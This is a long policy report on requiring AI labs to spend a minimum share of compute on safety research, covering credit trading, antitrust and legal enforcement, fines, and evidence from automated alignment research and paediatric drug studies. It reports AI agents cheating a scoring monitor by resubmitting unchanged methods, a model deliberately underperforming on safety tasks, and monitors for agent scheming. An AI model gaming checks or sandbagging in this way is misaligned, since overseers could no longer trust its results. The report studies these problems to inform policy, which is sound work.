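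The buy-out price would also have to keep up with the value of compute. If more capable models doubled the net cost of every unit, a price of $200 million would produce only 27 units, or about 13 percent. Britain raised its buy-out price in line with retail prices, but a safety floor would need a buy-out price tied to an AI-related price, such as the cost of renting chips, and set well above it.

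#### Trading with a rival

The example treats the labs as indifferent to each other's success. In the first row, B pays A about $1.5 billion for credits, which A could use to rent nearly nine units of compute for capabilities research. B might rather pay $200 million a unit to the fund than $150 million to its closest competitor. A might also refuse to sell, or charge almost $200 million, since B has nobody else to buy from. British electricity suppliers could buy certificates from many generators, but there are only a handful of frontier labs.

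B would have more choice if it could buy credits from outside the industry. A nonprofit or university could earn credits for safety research that auditors had approved and sell them to any lab. Buying these credits would not strengthen a rival, and it would support researchers who don't work for the labs. But auditors would have many more sellers to check, some of them short of money.

### Research that needs the lab's own models

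The main objection to all three arrangements is that the most useful safety research may depend on a lab's own models and staff. Outsiders can't study how a secret training method changes a model's behaviour, and the people who built the model know best where to look for problems. If B pays somebody else to do half its research, it's possible that nobody will study the problems specific to B's models. Carbon trading avoids this difficulty because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from.

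The projects that companies fund jointly fit this objection. None of the 11 project titles in the AI Safety Fund's second round mentions retraining a frontier model or studying its inner workings. Most concern tests, benchmarks or misuse in biology and cybersecurity. The fund had asked for work on these subjects, so the list does not prove that outsiders cannot do other work, but outsiders also need the least from a lab to study them.

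Some important research needs very little access. One of the grants went to Apollo Research for "black box" monitors, which check an AI agent's behavior for scheming without looking inside the model. A lab doesn't have to share its secrets for a project like that. Methods developed on open models can also work on closed ones, although someone at the lab still has to check that they do.

Labs can donate the compute and model access that outside researchers lack. The AI Futures Project notes that some approaches to safety need large amounts of compute, and its August plan would count donated compute towards the floor. The Alignment Project can already offer its researchers cloud computing and credits for using companies' models. Such credits usually let researchers query a model, but not inspect its internals or retrain it.

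At $2 per GPU-hour, Nvidia's $50 million a year would keep about 2,900 H100s running, or 0.3 percent of the example lab's compute. A rule should count donations in standard GPU-hours, as it would for a lab's own research, and require chips that researchers can use when they need them. Otherwise a lab could donate old machines or only the hours when its own staff aren't working.

Donating model access is harder, because a lab risks having its secrets stolen. Outsiders could work on the lab's premises, as the four groups inside OpenAI have begun to do, so that the lab doesn't have to send its model anywhere. EPRI did something similar with expensive demonstrations, which went ahead only if a member agreed to host the project and pay a large part of the cost. A safety fund could ask for hosts too, but a lab might volunteer only for projects that were unlikely to embarrass it, so the fund would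 need the right to choose the project and publish the result.

Staff are the hardest resource for companies to donate. If a company's best safety researchers spent half their time on a common project, they would have less time to help with its next model, and they could reveal information that its rivals wanted. Automated research might reduce this problem if companies let the common body use their strongest models as researchers.

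A rule could limit how much of its obligation a lab can buy out. Under a 20 percent floor, for example, each lab might have to do at least 10 percentage points itself, on its own most capable models, and could do, buy or donate the rest. This would not change the best outcome for A and B, in which B already does 10 units. But with a buy-out price of $60 million, B would have to do 10 units instead of 4, raising the two labs' total from 16 to 22. A small lab, whose share might not cover a single large experiment, could pool more of its obligation.

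## Legal analysis: who could impose a floor and how breaches would be punished

Somebody needs the legal power to enforce a minimum safety share, whether labs do the research themselves or pay others to do it. Companies can already fund safety research together at fairly low legal risk, but an agreement on how much each must do would invite lawsuits. A government would probably need a new law to make a minimum compulsory.

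### Agreements among companies

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price fixing and similar agreements without considering justifications. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition.

Joint safety research would probably pass that test because each lab can still do as much other research as it likes, whereas a floor takes away some of that freedom. If labs agree to spend at least 25 percent of their research compute on safety, they can spend at most 75 percent on capabilities, and customers could call that an agreement to improve products more slowly. If the floor is a share of all compute, labs could meet it by cutting services to customers instead, but a joint cut in services might raise prices.

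Developers might not be able to defend the agreement by arguing that it makes AI safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. One antitrust expert surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says this case arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety against lost competition.

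European law is at least as strict. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty specifically mentions agreements that limit technical development or investment. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A safety floor would differ from that agreement because it would make labs do more for the public, but a cap on capabilities research would look much more like it. The EU exempts some joint research, but competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25 percent, a limit the leading labs would probably exceed.

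A lawsuit is already testing the American rules. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI. They want triple damages and an injunction. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), their complaint relies on public statements and press reports and cites no internal documents. The complaint treats Amodei's September essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance.

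The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that these public statements amount to a binding agreement, since the executives did not agree on a rate of progress. A signed floor with a percentage and an auditor would remove that difficulty for future plaintiffs. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept companies' right to slow down individually and to ask the government for regulation. American law generally protects joint lobbying, so the labs could campaign together for a compulsory floor even if they could not safely agree on one.

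#### Protection under existing law

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge joint research by the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government within 90 days of signing, anyone who successfully sues them over the notified research can recover only actual damages, not triple damages. The Act would suit a pooled safety fund. But it generally excludes agreements that restrict or require a member's other research, as a floor on each lab's own work would.

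Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan, or ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for an advisory opinion. Most of the experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a new exemption, but many favoured such guidance, and one asked for "prompt (!)" responses. But a favourable letter would not stop customers from suing.

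Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. A floor could qualify if the government treated uncontrolled AI as a threat to infrastructure, but the attorney general would have to find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the same purpose. Unlike much of the Act, this section has no expiry date.

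Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for collective safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. That is probably right for research and warnings, but a binding minimum share of compute for safety is a harder case.

#### The campaign for an exemption

Amodei expects some forms of coordination to need government support, and in September he asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Labs could use that waiver to discuss a floor, but enforcing the floor would require a broader waiver. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin.

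*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff backed a bill in July 2026 to let AI companies share information about threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill. Sharing information about threats does not restrict anyone's research, as a floor would, so an exemption of this kind would not cover a floor.

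Companies have since asked for much more. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which the administration described as an attempt to keep out competitors. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Outside government, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

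With this much opposition, American labs seem unlikely to agree privately on a floor unless the government sponsors the agreement. A government willing to do that could also consider imposing the floor itself, which would bind labs that refused to sign.

### Federal powers

The Defense Production Act comes close to authorising compute-share plans in the United States. It lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote national defence, and data centres are facilities. Critics object that no American statute authorises such plans, and they are right that no federal law mentions a safety share.

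A floor based on those words would still be vulnerable in court. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defence needs without serious disruption. Compute may well be scarce, but presidents have mostly used the Act to get more of something, such as steel or ventilators. Using it to control how a company divides its own research would be new. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that an emergency-powers law allowing the president to "regulate" imports did not authorise tariffs. Judges might be similarly unwilling to read a general word like "allocate" as granting power over private research. The allocation power also lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it.

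The government would have a stronger legal position if it bought the research. The same Act lets it require companies to accept certain defence orders and fill them first. A supplier may refuse an order for a service it does not normally perform, so an order to a cloud company for chip time would be harder to refuse than an order to a lab for alignment research. But the government would have to pay, and 5 percent of the compute of the million-chip lab in the earlier example would cost $876 million a year.

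The government could also set a procurement condition, refusing to buy models from companies below a minimum safety share. OpenAI's June proposal for a federal framework already includes a procurement gate, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, though it concerns evaluations rather than research spending. An agency that imposed a minimum share without a new statute would need to explain how the share improved what the government was buying. Courts blocked a 2021 rule requiring contractors' employees to be vaccinated, partly because they thought it exceeded the president's power over purchasing. A lab could give up government sales if compliance cost more than the contracts were worth.

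#### Bills in Congress

A new statute would avoid most of these problems. The most natural place for a share is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. The House referred it to two committees that day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill's main duties concern safety frameworks, outside assessments, incident reports and emergency orders. But *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also defines "AI-related development expenditures" to cover money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI.

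Congress could base a safety share on that definition. It appears to exclude the ordinary cost of serving customers, so a lab's obligation would not grow just because it sold more. But the definition measures spending, which a lab could inflate more easily than GPU-hours.

The bill could also prevent states from adopting a floor. Its summary, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), describes a ban on new state obligations for AI developers concerning catastrophic risk. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a June draft from the same two sponsors proposed overriding state laws for three years. If Congress passed such a ban without setting a federal minimum share, states could not set one either.

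Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a July bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order dangerous systems shut down. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* covers a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Liability could lead companies to do more safety research, but each company would decide how much.

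*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI created only a voluntary framework and ruled out mandatory licences before deployment. Any new statute would need his signature or enough votes to override a veto. But Congress can act quickly in a crisis. It passed the 2008 bank rescue about two weeks after the Treasury asked for it.

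### State and European law

California's SB 53 could make a voluntary minimum for safety research enforceable, although it sets no minimum itself. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a company promised in its framework to use 10 percent of its compute for safety and used only 5 percent, the state attorney general could seek a penalty. The company could avoid a penalty by amending the framework first, but it would have to publish and explain the change.

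New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, but it does not set a share either. Either state could try to add one. A company with customers in the state would struggle to avoid the law by moving its headquarters, but it would probably argue that one state was regulating research worldwide. State legislation could also reduce companies' antitrust risk, because they are generally immune when they follow a clear state policy that officials actively supervise.

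The EU comes closest to requiring compute for safety. The AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce systemic risks, and its code of practice describes how they can comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise to give the people responsible for managing those risks appropriate resources, including computing power. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, while Meta refused.

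The word "appropriate" does not set a percentage, but regulators could ask a company why it thinks 2 percent is enough. A future version of the code could suggest a number. Making that number compulsory would be harder, because the Act regulates models that companies place on the European market and largely exempts research before that point. Much of the compute used to calculate a floor goes to such research.

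### Tax credits instead of compulsion

A government could avoid many of these legal problems by paying companies to do more. ARI proposes a 25 percent tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. The credit would end after ten years unless Congress renewed it. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings and maintain a public safety policy.

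In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel gives the example of a company that earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. The company receives a $10 million benefit, which Haykel describes as income exempt from tax. At the federal rate of 21 percent, that exemption would save the company only $2.1 million, or about 5 percent of its research costs. A $10 million tax credit would save it the full amount.

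Even the true credit would lead to far less safety research than a high floor would. In the earlier trading example, a unit of safety research (1 percent of a lab's compute) costs $175 million, so the credit would be worth about $44 million per unit. Lab A would do 8 units and lab B would do 2, so they would use an average of 5 percent of their compute for safety research instead of the 20 percent the floor requires.

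Requiring companies to spend more than last year would be weak protection in an industry growing this fast. A company would qualify if it raised its safety spending from $100 million to $101 million while its total budget grew from $1 billion to $3 billion, even though its safety share would have fallen from 10 to 3.4 percent. ARI's eight research areas also include data privacy and human-AI collaboration, so companies could relabel ordinary product work, as Chinese firms did to get a tax cut. Companies that make losses owe little tax, so Haykel suggests giving them a credit that they can sell or receive in cash from the government.

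### How large a fine would have to be

Suppose a lab with a compute budget of $17.5 billion a year must spend at least 25 percent of it on safety but spends only 15 percent. The shortfall leaves it an extra $1.75 billion of compute for other uses. If G is the lab's gain from the breach and p is the chance that it has to pay the fine, the fine must exceed G/p to deter the breach.

| Value to the lab of each $1 of compute it keeps | Gain | Minimum fine if p = 100% | Minimum fine if p = 50% | Minimum fine if p = 25% |
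| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | $1.75 billion | $1.75 billion | $3.5 billion | $7 billion |
| $2 | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $7 billion | $14 billion |

The second row could describe a lab that expects the extra research to put it ahead of its rivals. The same fine might therefore deter one lab but not another. In the trading example, cutting its safety share from 20 to 10 percent would save lab A $775 million and lab B $2.3 billion, after subtracting the lost benefits of safety research.

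Delay weakens deterrence further. If there is a 10 percent chance each month that the race ends and the lab no longer cares about fines, a fine due in a year has only 28 percent (0.9^12) of the deterrent effect of an immediate one. With a 50 percent chance of having to pay, the fine in the first row would have to rise from $3.5 billion to about $12.4 billion.

Existing and proposed penalties are mostly far smaller. The table shows the largest penalty each law would allow for a year-long shortfall if the law applied and the regulator treated the shortfall as one violation. The figures for the FRONTIER Act use the daily maximums in PolicyRisk's *HR9925*.

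| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of a $1.75 billion gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | $1 million | 0.06% |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.2% |
| FRONTIER Act, most violations | $365 million | 21% |
| EU AI Act, for a lab with $50 billion in revenue | $1.5 billion | 86% |
| FRONTIER Act, violating an emergency order | $3.65 billion | 209% |

Even if each of the 26 fortnightly reports counted as a separate violation, the SB 53 penalty would rise to only $26 million. A better rule would set the fine at a multiple of the market price of the missing compute. At four times the price, a 10-point shortfall would cost this lab $7 billion, and a 1-point shortfall would cost it $700 million. The US Constitution forbids grossly disproportionate fines, so a fine based on the size of the shortfall would be easier to defend than a flat one.

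Collecting a $7 billion fine could still take years. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants have a right to a jury trial when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) seeks civil penalties for fraud. Courts might let an agency decide cases without a jury under a wholly new safety law, but a lab facing a fine that large would certainly argue that it had the same right.

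#### Make-up obligations and licences

A regulator could instead order the lab to make up the missing research. The order should be in percentage points rather than GPU-hours, since a fixed number of GPU-hours becomes a smaller share of a growing lab's compute. If the floor is 25 percent and the lab spent a quarter at 15 percent, it might have to spend the next quarter at 45 percent, which is the floor plus twice the missing 10 points. The regulator wouldn't have to estimate what compute is worth, and the order would slow the lab down while the race is still on. However, a lab forced to triple its safety research in one quarter would probably waste some of it.

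The most severe threat would be to revoke a developer's licence. Newfoundland's oil board could make that threat, but American AI developers don't need a general licence. Even if Congress required one, a lab might not believe the threat, because closing the lab would cut off its customers. A more believable threat would be to bar the lab from starting new large training runs until it had made up the shortfall.

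#### False reports and whistleblowers

SB 53 already imposes some of the liability that Dean and Larsen want for false compute reports. It forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a company's framework, but excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. That exception could protect a company that generously counted mixed research as safety work.

Securities law carries heavier penalties, and executives who knowingly certify false financial reports can go to prison. But investors usually have to show that a false statement mattered to them and cost them money, and they might not lose anything if a company exaggerated its safety research and secretly used the compute to build a better product. Requiring truthful disclosure also does not enforce a floor, because a company that accurately reported a safety share of 3 percent would not have lied.

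Procurement would be useful for enforcing a floor. If a company falsely certified its safety share to win a federal contract, the government could sue under the False Claims Act for three times its losses. An employee can bring the case on the government's behalf and usually receives 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers.

Employees are especially important for detecting breaches because outsiders may be unable to recognise research relabelled as safety work. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a serious danger from catastrophic risk, but a false safety percentage may not count as such a danger. A law setting a floor should therefore explicitly protect anyone who reports false compute records, including contractors. It could also reward whistleblowers as the SEC does, by paying them 10 to 30 percent of large penalties. Ten percent of a $3.5 billion fine would be $350 million,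 which would compensate almost any employee for losing their job.

### Compulsory publication and the US Constitution

Companies could object that the publication rule in the AI Futures Project's August plan takes their property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses secrets it had promised to keep. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after the law made clear that disclosure was possible. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish each cigarette brand's ingredients.

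A floor would be easier to defend in court if it applied only to research that began after the law passed, because companies would know the terms in advance. Some companies would still argue that they had no real choice, because they could not stay in business without doing the research. If they won, the government might have to pay for the secrets or drop the publication requirement.

Companies could also claim that forced publication violates their freedom of speech. American courts have treated source code as speech in some cases. They are usually more willing to uphold laws that require companies to disclose plain facts about a product, but in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law requiring social media companies to report how they moderate certain kinds of content. A compute percentage is much less controversial than a moderation policy, so a duty to publish the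 percentage would probably be easier to defend than a duty to publish the research.

The August plan's alternative, in which auditors check research that stays secret, would avoid most of these objections. Congress could also let companies choose between publishing their research and having it audited confidentially.

### Developers in other countries

A country can enforce a floor against companies with offices, customers or data centres in its territory. The EU AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever it trained the model. A Chinese company that sells only in China would be outside the reach of both American and European law.

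Governments could refuse market access to foreign developers that do not meet the floor. A bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn provides for registration of foreign AI developers and a public registry, which would at least identify the companies. But a ban on sales would not stop people from downloading a model whose weights were already public, or stop the company from training the next one.

Checking a foreign company's share would be even harder. China's data security law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official permission. An American regulator could therefore demand a Chinese lab's compute records and get nothing unless the Chinese government agreed. The United States could make inspections a condition of export licences for chips, but this would give it no leverage over a lab that used only Chinese chips.

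## Evidence on whether required research produces results

Even if courts uphold a minimum safety share, it is useful only if the extra research produces new knowledge. No government has yet required an AI company to do a set share of safety research, so the evidence is indirect. Experiments with automated researchers give some idea of what compute produces when the people using it want results. An American law on testing medicines in children provides evidence on what happens when companies must do research they would rather avoid.

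### Problems with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring).

Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a training method and write it up before seeing any results. Another model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and posted the result to a forum the other four could read.

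Each failure had three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. If a model answered honestly 40 percent of the time before training and 70 percent after, the method closed 30 of the 60 missing points, or half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one benchmark. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

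For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods that Chen and colleagues tested on models up to 4.7 times the size still worked. Agents that worked on only one benchmark instead of several found no methods that generalised.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the researchers 20 percent. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150.

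The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it was luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and passed the capability check, which suggests that one untested idea is a weak baseline. Chen and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine.

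They also tried the approach on a much stronger model, using Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the model's alignment score reached 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. But the score covered only the same ten failures, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

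A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods that the study reported came from cheating, but a lab that only wanted to use up its required compute might not mind agents repeatedly rerunning the same method.

### Choosing the problem

All ten failures had benchmarks before the agents started. Much safety research has no comparable benchmarks, particularly research on dangers from models that do not exist yet. Someone has to judge which projects are worth doing, and AI models have so far done this badly.

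*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested whether models could tell which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs in which a confident researcher rated one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and the other models did about as well as guessing. Extra computing helped Fable 5, which scored only 48 percent at its low-effort setting. Of the five models tested with extra computing, only Fable 5 improved both at comparing two proposals and at scoring them one at a time.

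With only 92 pairs, pure guessing would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so the ranking of the models means little. The human standard is also shaky, because the researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time before the discussions. They disagreed partly because of careless reading, but also because they expected different techniques to work and valued importance, novelty and tractability differently, so a model's choice could occasionally be right when it differs from theirs.

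Models do much better once somebody has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight fixed problems in AI research and measured how much computing they needed to match the best human expert. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the expert, at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. The efficiency estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from slightly more efficient than the expert to more than four times as efficient.

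Two studies outside AI safety found a similar divide. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published research but were far worse at matching its concrete approaches. However, this test rewards predicting what researchers will do, so an original proposal could score badly.

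A floor would therefore readily lead to progress on failures that researchers already know how to measure, but it would help much less in finding unmeasured failures, which may be more dangerous. Capabilities research is often easier to score, which gives it an advantage. The problems in *TasteVal* are typical of frontier AI development, so the skill that makes required safety research cheaper also speeds up the capabilities research it has to keep pace with.

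Research can also create false confidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even if AI agents doing alignment research are not trying to deceive anyone, their work on hard-to-judge questions could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A company might then release a model, wrongly believing it had solved the problem. In that case, more research of the same kind could leave people less safe than if the company had admitted that it did not know.

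### What more compute adds

In an earlier Anthropic project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents reached a score of 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, where 1 meant doing as well as a model trained on correct answers. Anthropic says running the agents and training the models cost about $18,000.

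At $2 per GPU-hour, $18,000 buys 9,000 GPU-hours. Under a 5 percent floor, the million-chip lab in the earlier examples would have to spend that much compute on safety every 11 minutes. Even 150 runs of an experiment that needed 100 chips for three days would use less than a day of the required compute. A lab that size would soon run out of small, well-defined problems, and would have to start much larger experiments or find new things to measure.

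Running more attempts on the same problem has diminishing returns. If the quality of each method were an independent draw from a bell curve, ten times as many attempts would widen the gap between the best method and the average by only about a quarter. Agents that learn from each other should do better, but learning takes time. Chen and colleagues expect that some failures will appear only when a model has worked on a task for days. If each round of experiments takes three days and builds on the last, 50 rounds take 150 days, however many chips the lab has.

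Applying a known fix takes compute beyond what the research used, and the amount may grow more slowly than model size. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed data on training the Pythia family of small models to resist attacks. The compute needed to keep the attack success rate below 10 percent grew in proportion to model size to the power of 0.60, so a model ten times as large would need about four times as much (10^0.6). If the total compute budget grew in proportion to model size, a fix that took 10 percent of the budget for the smaller model would take about 4 percent for the larger one.

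Other risks could scale differently. With an exponent of 1.2, the same fix's share of the budget would grow from 10 percent to about 16 percent. Canale proves that the risk with the largest exponent determines what happens in the long run, and that for a common kind of mixed cost, measurements on small models underestimate the exponent for large ones. One favourable result on small classifiers is therefore a poor basis for setting a percentage.

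No experiment has measured how quickly safety knowledge grows with a frontier lab's total safety compute. Gan had to assume a relationship to model how a minimum safety share reduces risk, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the productivity of safety research as uncertain. On present evidence, doubling a lab's safety share could halve the remaining danger or barely change it.

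### Staff, ideas and access to models

Wen and colleagues write that a shortage of human researchers limits progress in alignment, because there are far too few people to pursue all the exciting directions. Automated research relieves this shortage on problems where results can be scored. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents in another 30 choose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, so ideas for solving these problems do not seem to be scarce either.

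People are still needed to decide what to measure. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a LessWrong post by frmsaul (2026), argues that delegating the scored problems would free researchers to work out how AI could cause harm, design new measures and interpret surprising results. On this view, labs under a high minimum safety share would be short of people who can turn a vague worry into a good test. Labs can't get more of these people by adding chips, although they could pay outside groups to build tests.

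AI models assigned to safety research may also underperform on purpose. frmsaul points to a report in which OpenAI described catching its GPT-6 Astra model doing this on safety research tasks. Under a compute floor, an auditor would still count the GPU-hours used for such work in full. Comparing a model's results on safety problems with its results on equally hard capabilities problems might reveal the underperformance, but only where both kinds of problem are scored.

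Access to proprietary models matters less for finding methods than for confirming that they work. Chen and colleagues ran their main experiments on models that anyone can download, so a university could repeat them, but only Anthropic could run the test on the early version of Claude Opus 4.8.

### Required studies of medicines for children

The automated researchers worked for people who wanted them to succeed. Drug companies often lack that motivation when they have to test a medicine in children, because they usually develop it for adults and can sell it once regulators approve it for adult use. The US Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) require such tests for certain new drugs. The company must add the findings to the drug's label whether or not they are favourable.

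The FDA specifies each study and its deadline, but many studies are not due until after the drug is on sale. Early results were poor. Hwang and colleagues found in 2018 that companies had completed only about a third of the required studies after a median of seven years (cited in McGonigle and Bourgeois, 2025, *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act*).

The fullest later evaluation, *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, by McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025), covers 338 studies required for 166 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2023. Of the 222 studies due by the end of 2024, companies had completed 55 percent, and only 24 percent by the original deadline. The FDA had granted extensions for more than half, averaging 2.9 years. The completion rate may be higher than in 2018 simply because these studies were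 followed for longer, a median of about nine years.

Extensions weaken the law because the FDA can send a noncompliance letter only after a company misses its final deadline. By 2023, the agency had granted more than 700 extensions. Some were surely reasonable, since it can be hard to find enough children with a disease to study, but public records aren't detailed enough to distinguish real obstacles from reluctance.

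The studies that companies finished put new information about children on the labels of 64 of the 117 drugs with studies due. There is no comparison group, so some of these studies might have happened without the law. Findings that a drug was unsafe or did not help children took an average of 8.3 years to reach the label, compared with 5.7 years for approvals for use in children.

The FDA chooses the study, but the company can delay it. A compute floor for AI labs, with fortnightly reports, would have nearly the opposite weakness, because a lab could not delay using the compute for long but could choose the project.

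### Whether unwilling companies would choose the easiest work

A lab that does safety research only because it must has every reason to pick the qualifying projects that burden it least. It has to use the required GPU-hours whichever projects it picks, so it would compare how much staff time each one needs, whether the result could be embarrassing or delay a launch, and whether customers would benefit.

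Suppose two safety projects use the same compute. In the first, AI agents reduce the number of false claims a chatbot makes, which takes one researcher and pleases customers. The second investigates whether the lab's own training methods make its models deceptive, which takes ten of the lab's best people and might stop a release. Both count equally toward the floor, so a reluctant lab will choose the first, which it might well have done without a floor. That project really is safety research, so the lab would not have to relabel other work, the way Chinese firms relabeled other expenses as research.

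The record on medicines for children offers some support for this argument.

| Main purpose of the study | Average planned length | Completed | Completed by the original deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How the body handles the drug, and its immediate effects | 3.2 years | 71% | 29% |
| Safety | 5.3 years | 56% | 29% |
| Whether the drug works | 6.5 years | 47% | 19% |

Companies were much more likely to finish the short studies than the long ones that test whether a drug works. They may have been avoiding expensive work, but long studies also have more time to go wrong. The differences in how often studies met their original deadlines were too small to rule out chance, which makes deliberate avoidance harder to prove.

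The methods in the automated research study cost very little and substantially reduced deception on the benchmarks, so cheap work can still be valuable. The argument is therefore strongest once labs have dealt with the measurable failures and would have to take on harder problems.

#### Publication

Requiring labs to publish would let outsiders see which projects the labs had chosen. There is reasonable evidence that companies disclose results when they have to. In the European Union, which has its own rules on testing medicines in children, *Delays in completion and results reporting of clinical trials* found that companies had reported results for 105 of 124 completed trials (85 percent). But disclosure did not get the difficult research done, as companies had completed only 38 percent of the required studies after a median of seven years.

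Publication can also make other research more productive. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents from reading one another's results on sycophancy, the best method closed 17 percent of the gap instead of 23 percent. They ran each version only once, and the agents shared a goal, unlike rival labs.

#### Outside grant-making

An independent fund would have no product to protect, so it could pay for research that a lab would avoid. That is a good reason to expect better choices, but no study appears to compare safety research chosen by independent funders with research chosen by labs that are required to do it. Baig and colleagues found that experts agreed only 53 percent of the time when they first read two proposals, so an independent fund's choice between two plausible projects may also depend mostly on who reviews them.

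#### Review of quality

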